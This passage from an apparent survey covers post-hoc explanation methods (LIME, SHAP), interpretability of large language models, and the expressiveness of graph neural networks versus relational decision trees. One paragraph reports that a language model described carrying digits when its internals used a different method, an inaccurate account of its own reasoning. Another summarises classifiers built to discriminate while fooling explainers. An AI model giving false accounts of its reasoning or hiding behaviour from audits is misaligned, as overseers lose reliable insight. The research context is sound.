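Even if the tree agreed with the network on every past application, it might not use the same features, as Rudin's re-arrest example illustrated. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds the practical objection that developers now have two models to troubleshoot.

### Unstable, unrealistic and conflicting explanations

With more than a few features, LIME can only sample the possible copies, and different samples may give different explanations. If the analyst used only four copies from the table, the first four rows would give debt a score of 40, but the last four would give it 20. Larger samples reduce this variation, and Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) nevertheless concludes that LIME explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook. Explanations also vary with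 LIME's settings. If each switched-off feature cut a copy's weight to a tenth instead of a half, debt would score 38 instead of 33, however many copies the analyst used.

The copies may also be unlike anything the model saw in training. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, examined a photograph that a network had labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they hid everything except the most important patch by filling each region with its average colour, the probability fell only to 77%, partly because the outlines of the hidden regions were still visible. When they used solid black instead, the network's top prediction became "Siberian husky". An explanation built from such images therefore depends partly on how the method hides parts of the image. Tables have a similar problem, since switching off one feature at a time can produce a record of a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same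 job.

A dishonest owner can exploit this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that discriminated by race on real records but followed a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule.

Different methods also give different explanations for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found this across several kinds of model and data. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had run into such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe. Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. In the loan example, debt scores 33 with LIME and 30 with SHAP, while removing it lowers the risk by 40. All three figures are correct, but few users know what each method measures.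 Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some inferences about how a model behaves.

Conflicting explanations matter most when the person supplying the explanation has something to gain from it. A bank with several defensible explanations for one refusal can choose the one hardest to challenge. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this ambiguity "cannot be resolved in principle", even for standard algorithms on simple datasets. The paper limits its criticism to adversarial settings, but outside audits are often adversarial, so the criticism weakens one of the main arguments for post-hoc methods. Auditors are better placed if they can query the model themselves and choose the explanation method and its settings.

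### How defenders answer the objections

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations are approximations. It argues that doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet patients still rely on those explanations. It also cites a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with highlighted image regions than when they came alone. With the highlighting, the radiologists were better at following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones.

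Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other trials, explanations made teams less accurate or more inclined to defer to the machine. They suggest remedies such as having doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Because the results are mixed, a hospital should test explanations on its own task before relying on them. A successful trial would show that the explanations help but, as Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighting example showed, not that they are faithful. Helpfulness may be enough for a radiologist, who can check a highlighted region against the X-ray, but a refused borrower usually has nothing to check the explanation against.

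Fleisher defends post-hoc explanations as idealized models, and argues that when LIME greys out parts of an image, it signals that those parts hardly matter, much as the ideal gas law signals that interactions between molecules hardly matter by ignoring them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because LIME also limits the number of non-zero weights to $K$. With $K = 10$, the eleventh most important patch gets a weight of zero even if it mattered a good deal.

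Oh argues that interpretable models are approximations too, since they simplify the world as explanations simplify a model. This is true, but even if the bank's small tree is wrong about who repays, its path is still the real reason for the refusal, whereas a surrogate that is wrong about the network gives the applicant a false reason.

Other defenders try to improve the methods. Sokol and Flach replace LIME's linear model with a shallow tree that covers several possible labels at once. The tree can represent interactions, and under certain conditions it matches the network perfectly on the altered images. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) proposes adapting explainers to the individual model, which might overcome low fidelity. Oh similarly reads Bilodeau's results as support for methods designed for a particular task. These are probably the best replies to the technical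 objections, but they are less convenient than having one method for every model.

### Large language models

Large language models are now the clearest case for post-hoc explanation, because millions of people already use them and no interpretable model has similar ability. Weight-sparse language models, which researchers train with most of the connections set to zero, are an early attempt to build one, and a later section discusses the computation they require. LIME and SHAP can score the words in a prompt, but they don't show the steps between the prompt and the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore study a model's activations, the numbers it computes during those steps.

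An individual activation is usually hard to interpret because it responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and $a_i$ is how strongly that direction is active. The term $b$ is the same for every input. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing $h$ closely while keeping nearly all the $a_i$ at zero. Researchers then read the passages that activate a direction most strongly and name the direction, for example "Texas". These named directions are called features, though they differ from the input features of a loan table.

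An attribution graph shows how such features affect one another on a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its edges show how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". This intervention is stronger evidence than a good surrogate fit because it changed the original model and had the predicted effect.

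The same study shows why a model's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. The graph instead showed one path estimating the sum's rough size and another working out its last digit.

Attribution graphs are still post-hoc explanations, and they have some of the weaknesses of surrogates. Lindsey and colleagues draw each graph from a more readable replacement model that only approximates the original, and add error terms to make up the difference. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

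Sparse autoencoders have an instability similar to LIME's. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one large example, the autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. A feature may therefore be a useful description of the activations without being a basic unit of the model's computation. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that simple linear classifiers applied directly to the activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and they gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

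More computing power may not remove these limits. Oh cites a proof by Adolfi and colleagues (2025) that finding small circuits that account for a network's behaviour is computationally intractable in most cases. Researchers therefore have to rely on approximate searches.

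## Why decision trees and linear rules fail on graphs

Decision trees and linear rules are propositional learners, so their input is a fixed list of feature values. In the loan table, a column has the same meaning in every row, so a debt threshold that suited past applicants also makes sense for the next one.

Graphs don't have a fixed set of columns. They vary in size, so the number of values varies too, and their nodes have no order, so no value belongs in a particular column. *Learning Relational Probability Trees* (Neville, Jensen and colleagues, 2003) points out that neighbourhoods of varying size make it difficult to apply conventional tree methods directly. *TREE-G* (Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) adds that a tree for whole graphs must be permutation invariant, meaning that its output doesn't change when the nodes are reordered.

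An analyst has to turn a graph into a table before using an ordinary decision tree or linear rule on it. The table can have one column for every possible edge, or a few columns that summarise the graph.

### A column for every possible edge

Suppose the bank wants to detect triangles in its network of guarantees. Three applicants who all guarantee one another bring in no outside money, so a triangle might be a warning sign. A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ possible edges. To give each of them a column $x_{uv}$, the analyst flattens the adjacency matrix into a single row. For five nodes, the rule for "contains a triangle" is

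$$(x_{12} \wedge x_{13} \wedge x_{23}) \vee (x_{12} \wedge x_{14} \wedge x_{24}) \vee \dots \vee (x_{34} \wedge x_{35} \wedge x_{45}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". It has one term for every set of three nodes, which makes 10 terms for five nodes and 1,140 for 20. The analyst can't leave any of them out, because a graph whose only edges form one particular triangle satisfies only that triangle's term.

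First-order logic, which uses variables to refer to objects, needs one line for graphs of every size:

$$\exists x\, \exists y\, \exists z\; \big(E(x,y) \wedge E(y,z) \wedge E(x,z)\big).$$

$E(x,y)$ means that $x$ and $y$ share an edge, and $\exists x$ means "there is a node $x$ such that". The formula is short because it doesn't specify which three nodes form the triangle.

A linear rule cannot express the pattern at all once there are four nodes. To see why, suppose some rule gives a positive score

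$$s(G) = b + \sum_{u<v} w_{uv}\, x_{uv}$$

to exactly those four-node graphs that contain a triangle. Renumbering a graph's nodes never creates or destroys a triangle, so all 24 renumberings of a graph must get scores on the same side of zero. Their average must be on that side too. But averaging over all renumberings gives every edge the same weight, the mean $\bar{w}$ of the six original weights. What remains is $b + \bar{w} \times (\text{number of edges})$, which depends only on how many edges the graph has.

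A triangle plus an isolated node has three edges, and so does a path on four nodes, so both graphs get the average score $b + 3\bar{w}$. That score would have to be positive for the triangle and not positive for the path, which is impossible. The same proof works for larger graphs, because adding isolated nodes changes neither the number of edges nor whether the graph contains a triangle.

A generalized additive model does no better, because a curve over a column of zeros and ones amounts to a single weight. Adding terms for pairs of edges would separate the triangle from the path, since two of the path's edges don't touch. It would not separate the triangle from a star, in which one node has an edge to each of the other three. Both graphs have three edges, and every two edges share a node, so the averaging argument applies again. The model therefore needs terms for three edges at once. Twenty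 nodes have 190 possible edges and more than 1.1 million sets of three edges. An analyst could include only the 1,140 sets that form triangles, but would have to know beforehand that triangles matter.

### Can a large enough tree do it?

Unlike a linear rule, a decision tree can represent any Boolean function of a fixed list of edges, including "contains a triangle", because it can test one edge after another until it has determined the whole graph. A suitable tree therefore exists, but to succeed on graphs it must also be small enough to read, give the same prediction when the nodes are renumbered, and work on graphs outside the training data.

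Suppose a graph's 20 nodes are split into two groups, with every possible edge between the groups and none within them. The graph has no triangle, because any three nodes include two from the same group. There are $2^{19} - 1 = 524{,}287$ ways to split the nodes, and each resulting graph needs its own leaf, so the tree must have at least that many leaves.

Suppose two of these graphs shared a leaf. Every edge tested on the way there would be present in both graphs or absent from both, so a graph that combined all their edges would reach the same leaf. But because the divisions differ, some edge of one graph joins two nodes that are in the same group in the other. In that other graph, both nodes have edges to every node in the opposite group, so the combined graph contains a triangle. The tree would then give the same answer for graphs with and without a triangle, so a correct tree cannot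 send two of these graphs to the same leaf.

Any correct tree for 20 nodes therefore has more than half a million leaves, and the minimum roughly doubles with each extra node. A path that ends in "no triangle" is also too long to be a short explanation, unlike the path for Rudin's refused borrower. A graph on 20 nodes can have at most 100 edges without containing a triangle, so the path must include tests showing that at least 90 of the 190 possible edges are missing.

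A tree's tests also depend on how the nodes are numbered. In the bank's graph, applicants 2, 3 and 4 form the triangle, and a tree could learn to recognise it by testing $x_{23}$, $x_{24}$ and $x_{34}$. Swapping the numbers of applicants 1 and 4 moves the triangle to nodes 1, 2 and 3, so $x_{34}$ becomes 0 and the tree misses it. Ordinary tree training does not enforce permutation invariance. The analyst could add renumbered copies of the training graphs, but 20 nodes have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings. Sorting the nodes first, for instance by their number of edges, leaves ties, and one new edge could move many nodes to different columns.

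Decision trees also generalize poorly for the same reason. What a tree learns about triangles among nodes 1, 2 and 3 does not carry over to nodes 4, 5 and 6, whose edges are in different columns. Adding a twenty-first applicant creates 20 new columns that the tree has no tests for. A GNN avoids both problems by applying the same message and update functions at every node, so what it learns from one part of a graph also applies to other parts and to graphs of other sizes.

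### Summaries of the neighbours

The alternative is to compute columns that don't depend on the numbering. *Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning* (Jensen and Neville, 2002) gives the example of predicting a film's box-office receipts from whether its oldest actor is over 65. This test works for a cast of any size, listed in any order, because it depends only on the highest age.

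The same applies to summaries of a whole graph. If $f$ lists one feature for all the nodes, then $Af$ lists the sum of that feature over each node's neighbours. Renumbering turns it into

$$(PAP^\top)(Pf) = P(Af),$$

which contains the same numbers in a different order, since $P^\top P$ is the identity. Taking the sum, mean, minimum or maximum of those numbers then gives a column that is permutation invariant. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use this argument to prove that their own tree is invariant.

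But a summary may discard the information that matters. Suppose the bank also has a network of payments between accounts, has flagged some accounts for fraud, and wants to find every account with at least two flagged neighbours.

| Account | Neighbours | Flagged neighbours | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only account A fits the pattern, but A and B have the same mean and maximum. A tree or linear rule with only those two columns must give them the same prediction, however much data it trains on. Adding a count of flagged neighbours distinguishes them, because A has two and B has one.

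The count also fails if the pattern is one step deeper, such as "some neighbour has at least two flagged neighbours". Suppose accounts C and D each have two neighbours, and each of those neighbours has two further neighbours. Both C and D have two flagged accounts two steps away and no flagged neighbours. C's two flagged accounts are connected to the same neighbour, while D's are split between its two neighbours, so only C fits the pattern. The two networks have the same shape, so statistics about their edges don't help either.

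A column for the largest flagged count among an account's neighbours would separate C, with a value of 2, from D, with a value of 1. One more column is always enough if the analyst already knows the pattern, but otherwise the number of candidates grows quickly. With ten yes-or-no features and a choice of sum, mean, minimum or maximum at each step, there are $10 \times 4^3 = 640$ possible columns for patterns three steps deep. Allowing one of ten conditions, or none, on each of the two nodes along the way raises the number to 77,440.

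Some patterns require those extra conditions. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues construct two four-node graphs that no tree can separate using columns that summarise one feature at a time. In terms of the loan example, the four applicants in each graph have every combination of high or low income and high or low debt, and a single edge connects two of them. In one graph, the edge connects the applicant with high income and high debt to the applicant with low income and low debt. In the other graph, it connects the remaining two applicants.

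Both graphs have the same shape and the same four applicants. In both, the edge joins a high income to a low one and a high debt to a low one. But the linked applicant with high income has high debt in one graph and low debt in the other. To detect this difference, a test has to select the high-income applicants first and then look at the debts of those with an edge. Relational trees, which the next section describes, can build such selections during training.

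### A ring and two triangles

Some graphs are hard to separate even with many sensible columns. A ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes and six edges, and every node has two neighbours. The full list of neighbour counts is therefore the same for both graphs, and so is any column computed from it, such as the mean or maximum.

Replacing the tree with a standard GNN doesn't help. The reason comes from the Weisfeiler-Leman test (1-WL), an older procedure for checking whether two graphs might be the same. It has three steps:

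1. Give every node a starting label based on its features, or the same label if it has none.
2. Give each node a new label that depends on its old label and the collection of its neighbours' labels. Two nodes get the same new label only if both of these match.
3. Repeat until the labels stop dividing the nodes into smaller groups. If the two graphs have different numbers of nodes with some label, they are different graphs.

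When the test ignores the features, all four nodes in the bank's graph of applicants start with the same label. After one round, node 1 has its own label because it has one neighbour, node 2 has its own because it has three, and nodes 3 and 4 share a label because they have two each. Further rounds never separate nodes 3 and 4, which is correct because swapping them leaves the edges unchanged.

The test cannot distinguish the ring from the two triangles. Every node starts with the same label and has two neighbours with that label, so every node gets the same new label in each round, and both graphs end with six identical labels.

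The same thing happens in a GNN. In the simplest version from the first section, each node adds its neighbours' values to its own. If every node starts at 1, every node in both graphs has a value of 3 after one round and 9 after two. A readout that adds up the nodes gives 54 for both the ring and the triangles. Learned functions would produce different numbers, but every node would still have the same one.

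If the 1-WL test gives two nodes the same label, every standard message-passing GNN classifies them alike. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) credits two teams, one led by Morris and the other by Xu, with proving this in 2019. A GNN whose functions always give different outputs for different inputs can distinguish all the nodes that the test distinguishes, but no others.

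A decision tree can do better here if it has the right column. The diagonal of $A^3$ counts the three-step walks that return to their starting node. Each triangle contributes six of these, from three starting points and two directions, so the diagonal sums to 12 for the two triangles and 0 for the ring. One split on that total separates them. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use the same count on two graphs in which every node has four neighbours to prove that their tree can separate some graphs that no message-passing GNN can. A model's expressiveness therefore depends on which tests it can make, and an opaque model can't necessarily make more of them than an interpretable one.

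The limit can matter for real molecules. Decalin and bicyclopentyl are both hydrocarbons with ten carbon atoms. Decalin has two six-atom rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl has two five-atom rings with a bond between them. In both, two neighbouring carbons have three carbon neighbours and the other eight have two, in arrangements that 1-WL cannot tell apart. A GNN that receives only the atoms and bonds must give both molecules the same prediction. Richer node features can remove the problem. For example, including ring size in each carbon's features would give the two molecules different starting labels.

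### What graph neural networks can express

1-WL shows which graphs a GNN cannot separate, but not which patterns it can learn to recognise. Barceló and colleagues identified those patterns by comparing GNNs with two logics.

Graded modal logic describes a node through its neighbours. A formula can mention the node's own features, combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and use the operator $\Diamond^{\geq k}\varphi$, which means "at least $k$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$". *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example $p_1 \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 2} p_2$, which is true of a node that has property $p_1$ and at least two neighbours with property $p_2$. The two fraud patterns are

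$$\Diamond^{\geq 2}\,\text{flagged} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond^{\geq 1}\,\Diamond^{\geq 2}\,\text{flagged}.$$

Counting logic C2 is first-order logic with only two variables, plus quantifiers such as "there are at least three". It can express everything that graded modal logic can, and it can also refer to nodes with no edge to the current one. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (Pluska, Welke and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula $\forall x\, \exists^{=2} y\, E(x,y)$, which means that every node has exactly two neighbours. The ring and the two triangles both satisfy it. They satisfy exactly the same C2 formulas, so the one-line formula for a triangle needs a third variable.

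Barceló and colleagues proved two main results. First, plain GNNs only pass messages between neighbours, for a fixed number of rounds, and among the node properties that first-order logic can define, they can compute exactly those that graded modal logic can express. Second, GNNs that also perform a readout over the whole graph in every round and pass the result to each node can compute every property in C2. The second result doesn't rule out that these GNNs can compute other properties too.

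The proof that plain GNNs can compute every graded modal formula shows how to build the network, using one number at each node for each part of the formula. For the fraud patterns, let $\text{clip}(z)$ set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Two rounds are enough:

$$a_v = \text{clip}\Big(\sum_{w \in N(v)} \text{flagged}_w - 1\Big), \qquad c_v = \text{clip}\Big(\sum_{w \in N(v)} a_w\Big).$$

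The number $a_v$ is 1 if node $v$ has at least two flagged neighbours and 0 otherwise. The number $c_v$ is 1 if at least one neighbour of $v$ has $a = 1$ and 0 otherwise. Account C has one neighbour with $a = 1$, so its $c$ is 1. Account D's two neighbours each have only one flagged neighbour, so $a$ is 0 for both of them and D's $c$ is 0. The GNN thus computes the column that the analyst had to think of in advance. This small network is also readable, but training rarely produces weights this tidy.

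A plain GNN with $L$ rounds cannot use information from more than $L$ edges away, so it cannot compute the pattern "this node is red and there is a blue node somewhere in the graph". In a chain of $L + 2$ red nodes, for example, the first node doesn't fit the pattern. Recolouring the last node blue makes the first node fit, but the two are $L + 1$ edges apart, so the GNN's output at the first node stays the same. A single readout over the whole graph removes this difficulty.

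This pattern also shows that separating nodes and recognising a property are different abilities. By a classical result, 1-WL gives two nodes in a graph the same labels exactly when they satisfy the same C2 formulas. Plain GNNs can match 1-WL at separating nodes, but no plain GNN computes the red-and-blue pattern, even though it is in C2. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) explains that results about separating nodes allow a different GNN for each size of graph, whereas a GNN that recognises a property has to be right on graphs of every size.

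The restriction to first-order properties also matters. The same paper notes that a GNN can test whether a node has twice as many neighbours of one type as of another, which graded modal logic cannot express. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a node has an even number of neighbours, which no first-order formula can express. GNNs need exact arithmetic for these tests. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues show in *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats* that when a computer adds rounded numbers from smallest to largest, the total eventually stops growing. A GNN that adds this way can count neighbours only up to some bound, so it cannot test for an even number in general. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025)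 finds that GNNs with bounded counting can express exactly the same properties as graded modal logic.

A GNN may also fail to learn a pattern that it could represent. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 artificial graphs to find red nodes in graphs that contained a blue node. On chains of nodes, a one-layer GNN with readouts classified every test node correctly. A plain GNN with seven layers classified 89% correctly, but rejecting every node would have scored about 80%. On a harder pattern with three nested conditions, a three-layer GNN with readouts reached only 80% on graphs of the training size and 75% on larger ones, although the theorem guarantees that some GNN with readouts computes the pattern perfectly. Readouts didn't help on a real benchmark of interacting proteins, where the plain GNN scored 97.5 out of 100 and the one with readouts 95.4. Extra expressiveness is useful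 only if the data contain patterns that need it, and on some datasets the connections hardly matter.

### Tests with no immediate benefit

A relational learner avoids the problem of fixed columns because its tests can refer to other objects and their connections. It can directly test whether some neighbour has at least two flagged neighbours. However, it still has to find that test, and the usual way of growing a tree makes this difficult.

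Most tree algorithms are greedy, which means that at each step they choose the one test that best separates the classes. Suppose 50 of 100 past loan applicants defaulted. A relational learner might first test whether an applicant has a guarantor, and then whether that guarantor has missed a payment.

| Group | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 20 | 10 | 50% |
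| Has a guarantor | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Guarantor has missed a payment | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Guarantor has not missed a payment | 40 | 4 | 10% |

The first test only checks whether there is a guarantor. The default rate is 50% either way, so the test has no measurable benefit, and a greedy algorithm will choose any other test that shifts the rate even slightly. It may then never reach the useful second test.

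Ordinary trees also have this weakness when two features matter only in combination. *An Efficient Approximation to Lookahead in Relational Learners* describes relational learners as especially prone to it. This is because every step along an edge may need a test that only introduces the next object. The standard remedy is lookahead, in which the algorithm evaluates several tests together before choosing. With 100 candidate tests, that means 10,000 ordered pairs or a million ordered triples at each split. The paper warns that lookahead makes running time grow exponentially and may also cause overfitting, because some of the many combinations will fit the training data by chance.

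A designer can add the combination "some guarantor has missed a payment" as a single test. This solves the problem for patterns one step away, but not for patterns that involve the guarantor's other borrowers, who are two steps away.

### Examples that share neighbours

Most learning algorithms assume that training examples are independent. Examples from a single graph often aren't, and this can lead an algorithm to choose a meaningless feature.

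Jensen and Neville demonstrated this with 1,383 films released in the United States between 1995 and 2000. The task was to predict whether a film took more than $2 million in its opening weekend. In each of 1,000 trials, they gave every film, actor, director, producer and studio a random yes-or-no attribute. An algorithm then ranked the five features by how strongly each correlated with success. None of the features contained information, so each should have come first in about 20% of trials. The studio feature came first in 74.2%. When the researchers also assigned the films' success at random, that figure fell to 21.4%.

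Two properties of the data combine to cause this bias. Jensen and Neville call the first one concentrated linkage, which means that many examples connect to the same object. When every example has exactly one such object, they measure it as

$$L = \frac{|X| - |Y|}{|X|},$$

where $|X|$ is the number of examples and $|Y|$ is the number of objects they connect to. The 1,383 films came from 128 studios, so $L$ is 0.91. The second property is autocorrelation, which means that examples connected to the same object tend to have the same outcome. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.47 for films from the same studio.

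In the extreme case, each studio's films would either all succeed or all fail. A random studio attribute would then have only 128 independent chances to match the outcomes, but the algorithm would score it as if there were 1,383. Small samples produce strong chance correlations more often than large ones, so some studio feature would often appear strongly predictive. Jensen and Neville prove that in this case the effective number of examples is the number of studios. In simulations with 1,000 examples, high linkage and high autocorrelation together reduced the effective number almost tenfold. Both have to be high for this to happen. Autocorrelation was even higher among films with the same director, at 0.65, but most directors had made few of the films, and director features ranked first in only 6% of trials.

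This is a particular danger for interpretable models. A small tree that splits on a studio feature that looks predictive only by chance is still faithful, because the split does determine its predictions. Readers who see that feature at the top of the tree can easily think of a reason why it should matter. The bank could make the same mistake if one guarantor backed hundreds of loans. Con Edison's staff could spot a feature that didn't belong, but a feature that is predictive only by chance may look reasonable.

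Neville and colleagues list another bias, which arises when examples of one class have more neighbours than examples of the other. Suppose defaulters typically have five guarantors and other applicants have one, and someone flips a coin for every guarantor. The test "at least one guarantor's coin came up heads" is true for about 97% of the defaulters and 50% of the others. The test seems to predict default only because defaulters have more guarantors.

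Correcting these biases is harder than detecting them. Jensen and Neville could estimate how uncertain each feature's score was by repeatedly resampling the links, but neither of the two ranking methods they built on those estimates significantly improved the choice of features. Penalising every uncertain feature would also penalise useful ones, such as some of the studio attributes. Jensen and Neville recommend keeping the data in relational form, because flattening it into a table hides the shared objects that an analyst would need to adjust for. A collection of separate molecules avoids the linkage problem because no two examples share a node, but web pages, citations and fraud records usually have it.

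## Trees, rules and additive models rebuilt for graphs

An ordinary decision tree can't learn that a guarantor's missed payments matter, because its tests can't refer to the guarantor. Several research groups argue that this limitation is the only reason simple models fail on graphs, and that if their tests could refer to connections, they could compete with GNNs and stay readable. Researchers in relational learning began building models with such tests in the 1990s, and newer designs borrow ideas from GNNs.

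### Tests that introduce an object

Hendrik Blockeel and Luc De Raedt published TILDE, a learner of first-order decision trees, in 1998. Its tests are short logical queries with variables. One test can introduce an object, and later tests on the same path can refer to it. A small tree for the bank might have two tests:

1. Does applicant $x$ have a guarantor $y$?
2. If so, has $y$ missed a payment?

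Write $G(x,y)$ for "$y$ guarantees $x$" and $M(y)$ for "$y$ has missed a payment". An applicant who passes both tests satisfies $\exists y\,(G(x,y) \wedge M(y))$. The second test succeeds if any guarantor has missed a payment, so an applicant who passes the first test and fails the second satisfies

$$\exists y\, G(x,y) \;\wedge\; \neg \exists y\,\big(G(x,y) \wedge M(y)\big).$$

In words, the applicant has at least one guarantor, and none of them has missed a payment. This is a stronger condition than "some guarantor has a clean record", which is an easy misreading of the branch. TILDE also can't use $y$ again after a failed test, because there is no such guarantor to refer to.

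TILDE can introduce any number of variables, so three linked tests can describe a triangle. Its main difficulty is that its search is greedy, so it often requires the computationally heavy lookahead described earlier.

### Turning relations into columns

Propositionalization converts graph data into a table that an ordinary learner can use unchanged. A program generates many yes-or-no questions about each example's connections, records the answers as columns, and passes the table to any tree, scorecard or additive model.

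The classic illustration is a puzzle by the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski. Five trains run east and five run west, and each has a few cars that differ in length, roof, shape and load. The task is to find a rule for the direction. One that works is that a train runs east if it has a car that is both short and closed:

$$\exists c\,\big(\text{car}(t,c) \wedge \text{short}(c) \wedge \text{closed}(c)\big).$$

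The columns "has a short car" and "has a closed car" don't show whether any one car is both short and closed, because a train with a short open car and a long closed one has a yes in both. The table needs a separate column for that combination. As with summaries of neighbours, the number of possible columns grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no properties give 175 combinations of up to three.

The resulting model can be as readable as any small tree if the table includes the right column. TILDE assembles combinations during training, so it avoids building most of these columns, but it may miss a good combination that propositionalization would have included.

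### TREE-G: splits that remember a set of nodes

TREE-G keeps the ordinary way of growing a tree and replaces only the test. To classify node $i$, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use

$$\Big(\big(A^d \circ M(S)\big) f_k\Big)_i > \theta.$$

Here $f_k$ lists feature $k$ for every node, and $A^d$ counts the $d$-step walks between each pair of nodes. Multiplying entry by entry ($\circ$) by the mask $M(S)$ of zeros and ones keeps only the walks that start in the set $S$. The test adds up feature $k$ over all $d$-step walks that start in $S$ and end at $i$, and compares the total with the threshold $\theta$.

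At the top of the tree, $S$ contains every node. Each split divides its set into the nodes that pass its test and those that fail, and splits further down can use either part. The same rule produces the sets on every graph, so they adapt to graphs of any size.

TREE-G can express the harder fraud pattern, "some neighbour has at least two flagged neighbours", with two splits. The top split counts an account's flagged neighbours with a threshold of 1, which creates the set of accounts with at least two. The next split counts an account's neighbours in that set, with a threshold of 0. Account C has one such neighbour and account D has none. Both accounts fail the top test, but TREE-G can still use the set that the test created, whereas TILDE cannot reuse a variable introduced in a failed test.

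Training is still greedy, so TREE-G creates the set only if the top split looks useful on its own. The search is also larger than for an ordinary tree. For whole-graph predictions, TREE-G chooses among four kinds of mask and combines the node values by sum, mean, minimum or maximum. With walks of up to two steps and sets from the last two splits, the paper's formula gives at most 160 candidate quantities per node feature at each split, compared with one for an ordinary tree.

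Bechler-Speicher and colleagues tested TREE-G with gradient boosting, which adds up many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These ensembles beat every GNN in the comparison on seven of ten whole-graph benchmarks. On Mutagenicity, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria, the ensemble scored 83.0% and the best GNN 72.2%. On NCI1, which concerns activity against cancer, the ensemble scored 75.9%, behind GIN's 79.1%.

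TREE-G's result on Mutagenicity is probably partly due to weak competitors. Even without edges, it scored 77.0%, higher than all the GNNs. GIN scored 69.4%, but *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported 83.0% for GIN on the same molecules, using a different data split. The comparison between versions of TREE-G is better evidence. With edges but without the remembered sets, it scored 77.2%, so the sets account for almost all of the improvement over the version without edges.

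A single TREE-G tree is readable, but these scores come from ensembles of dozens of trees, which are too many to follow at once. To explain an ensemble, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues count how often each node appears in the sets used along a graph's path through each tree. They rank the nodes by this count, halve the weight with each step down the ranking, and give more influence to trees with larger outputs. In a demonstration with 50 trees, the highest-scoring parts of two molecules were carbon rings and NO₂ groups, which chemists associate with mutations. But these node scores only summarize the ensemble, and they have much the same weakness as a post-hoc explanation, because a node can belong to many sets without changing the result of any test.

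### Trees that pass messages

GraphChef, which Müller and colleagues published in 2024, uses decision trees inside message passing. According to Pluska and colleagues, it starts from a GNN that gives each node something very close to a single category in every round, rather than a long list of numbers. Decision trees then replace the neural networks that assign the categories.

In the fraud example, the first tree might put an account in category 1 if it has at least two flagged neighbours and in category 2 otherwise. The second tree would raise an alert for any account with a neighbour in category 1. A reader can follow every round, but has to work out what each category means. GraphChef also requires its own kind of GNN, so it can't convert a GNN that an organisation already has.

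Pluska and colleagues' iterated decision trees can learn from an ordinary message-passing GNN. The algorithm works through the GNN's layers in order:

1. Make a table with a row for every node in the training graphs. The columns hold the node's own features, their totals over its neighbours, and their totals over the node and its neighbours together.
2. Train a tree, at most two tests deep, to predict the numbers that the GNN attaches to each node after its first round.
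3. Group leaves with similar predictions, and add a yes-or-no column for each group that records which nodes reach it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later round, using the enlarged table.
5. Train a final tree on counts over the whole graph, to predict either the GNN's answer or the true label.

The new columns let a later tree count neighbours that satisfy an earlier formula, so each layer can add a level of nesting. Every layer contains several trees, each trained on a random selection of columns, because this improved accuracy on new graphs.

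With enough layers, iterated trees can express every formula in the counting logic C2. Pluska and colleagues also added tests on proportions, such as "more than half of the neighbours are flagged", to match GNNs that average over neighbours. GNNs can compute every formula in this extended language, but they can also test whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones, which the language can't express.

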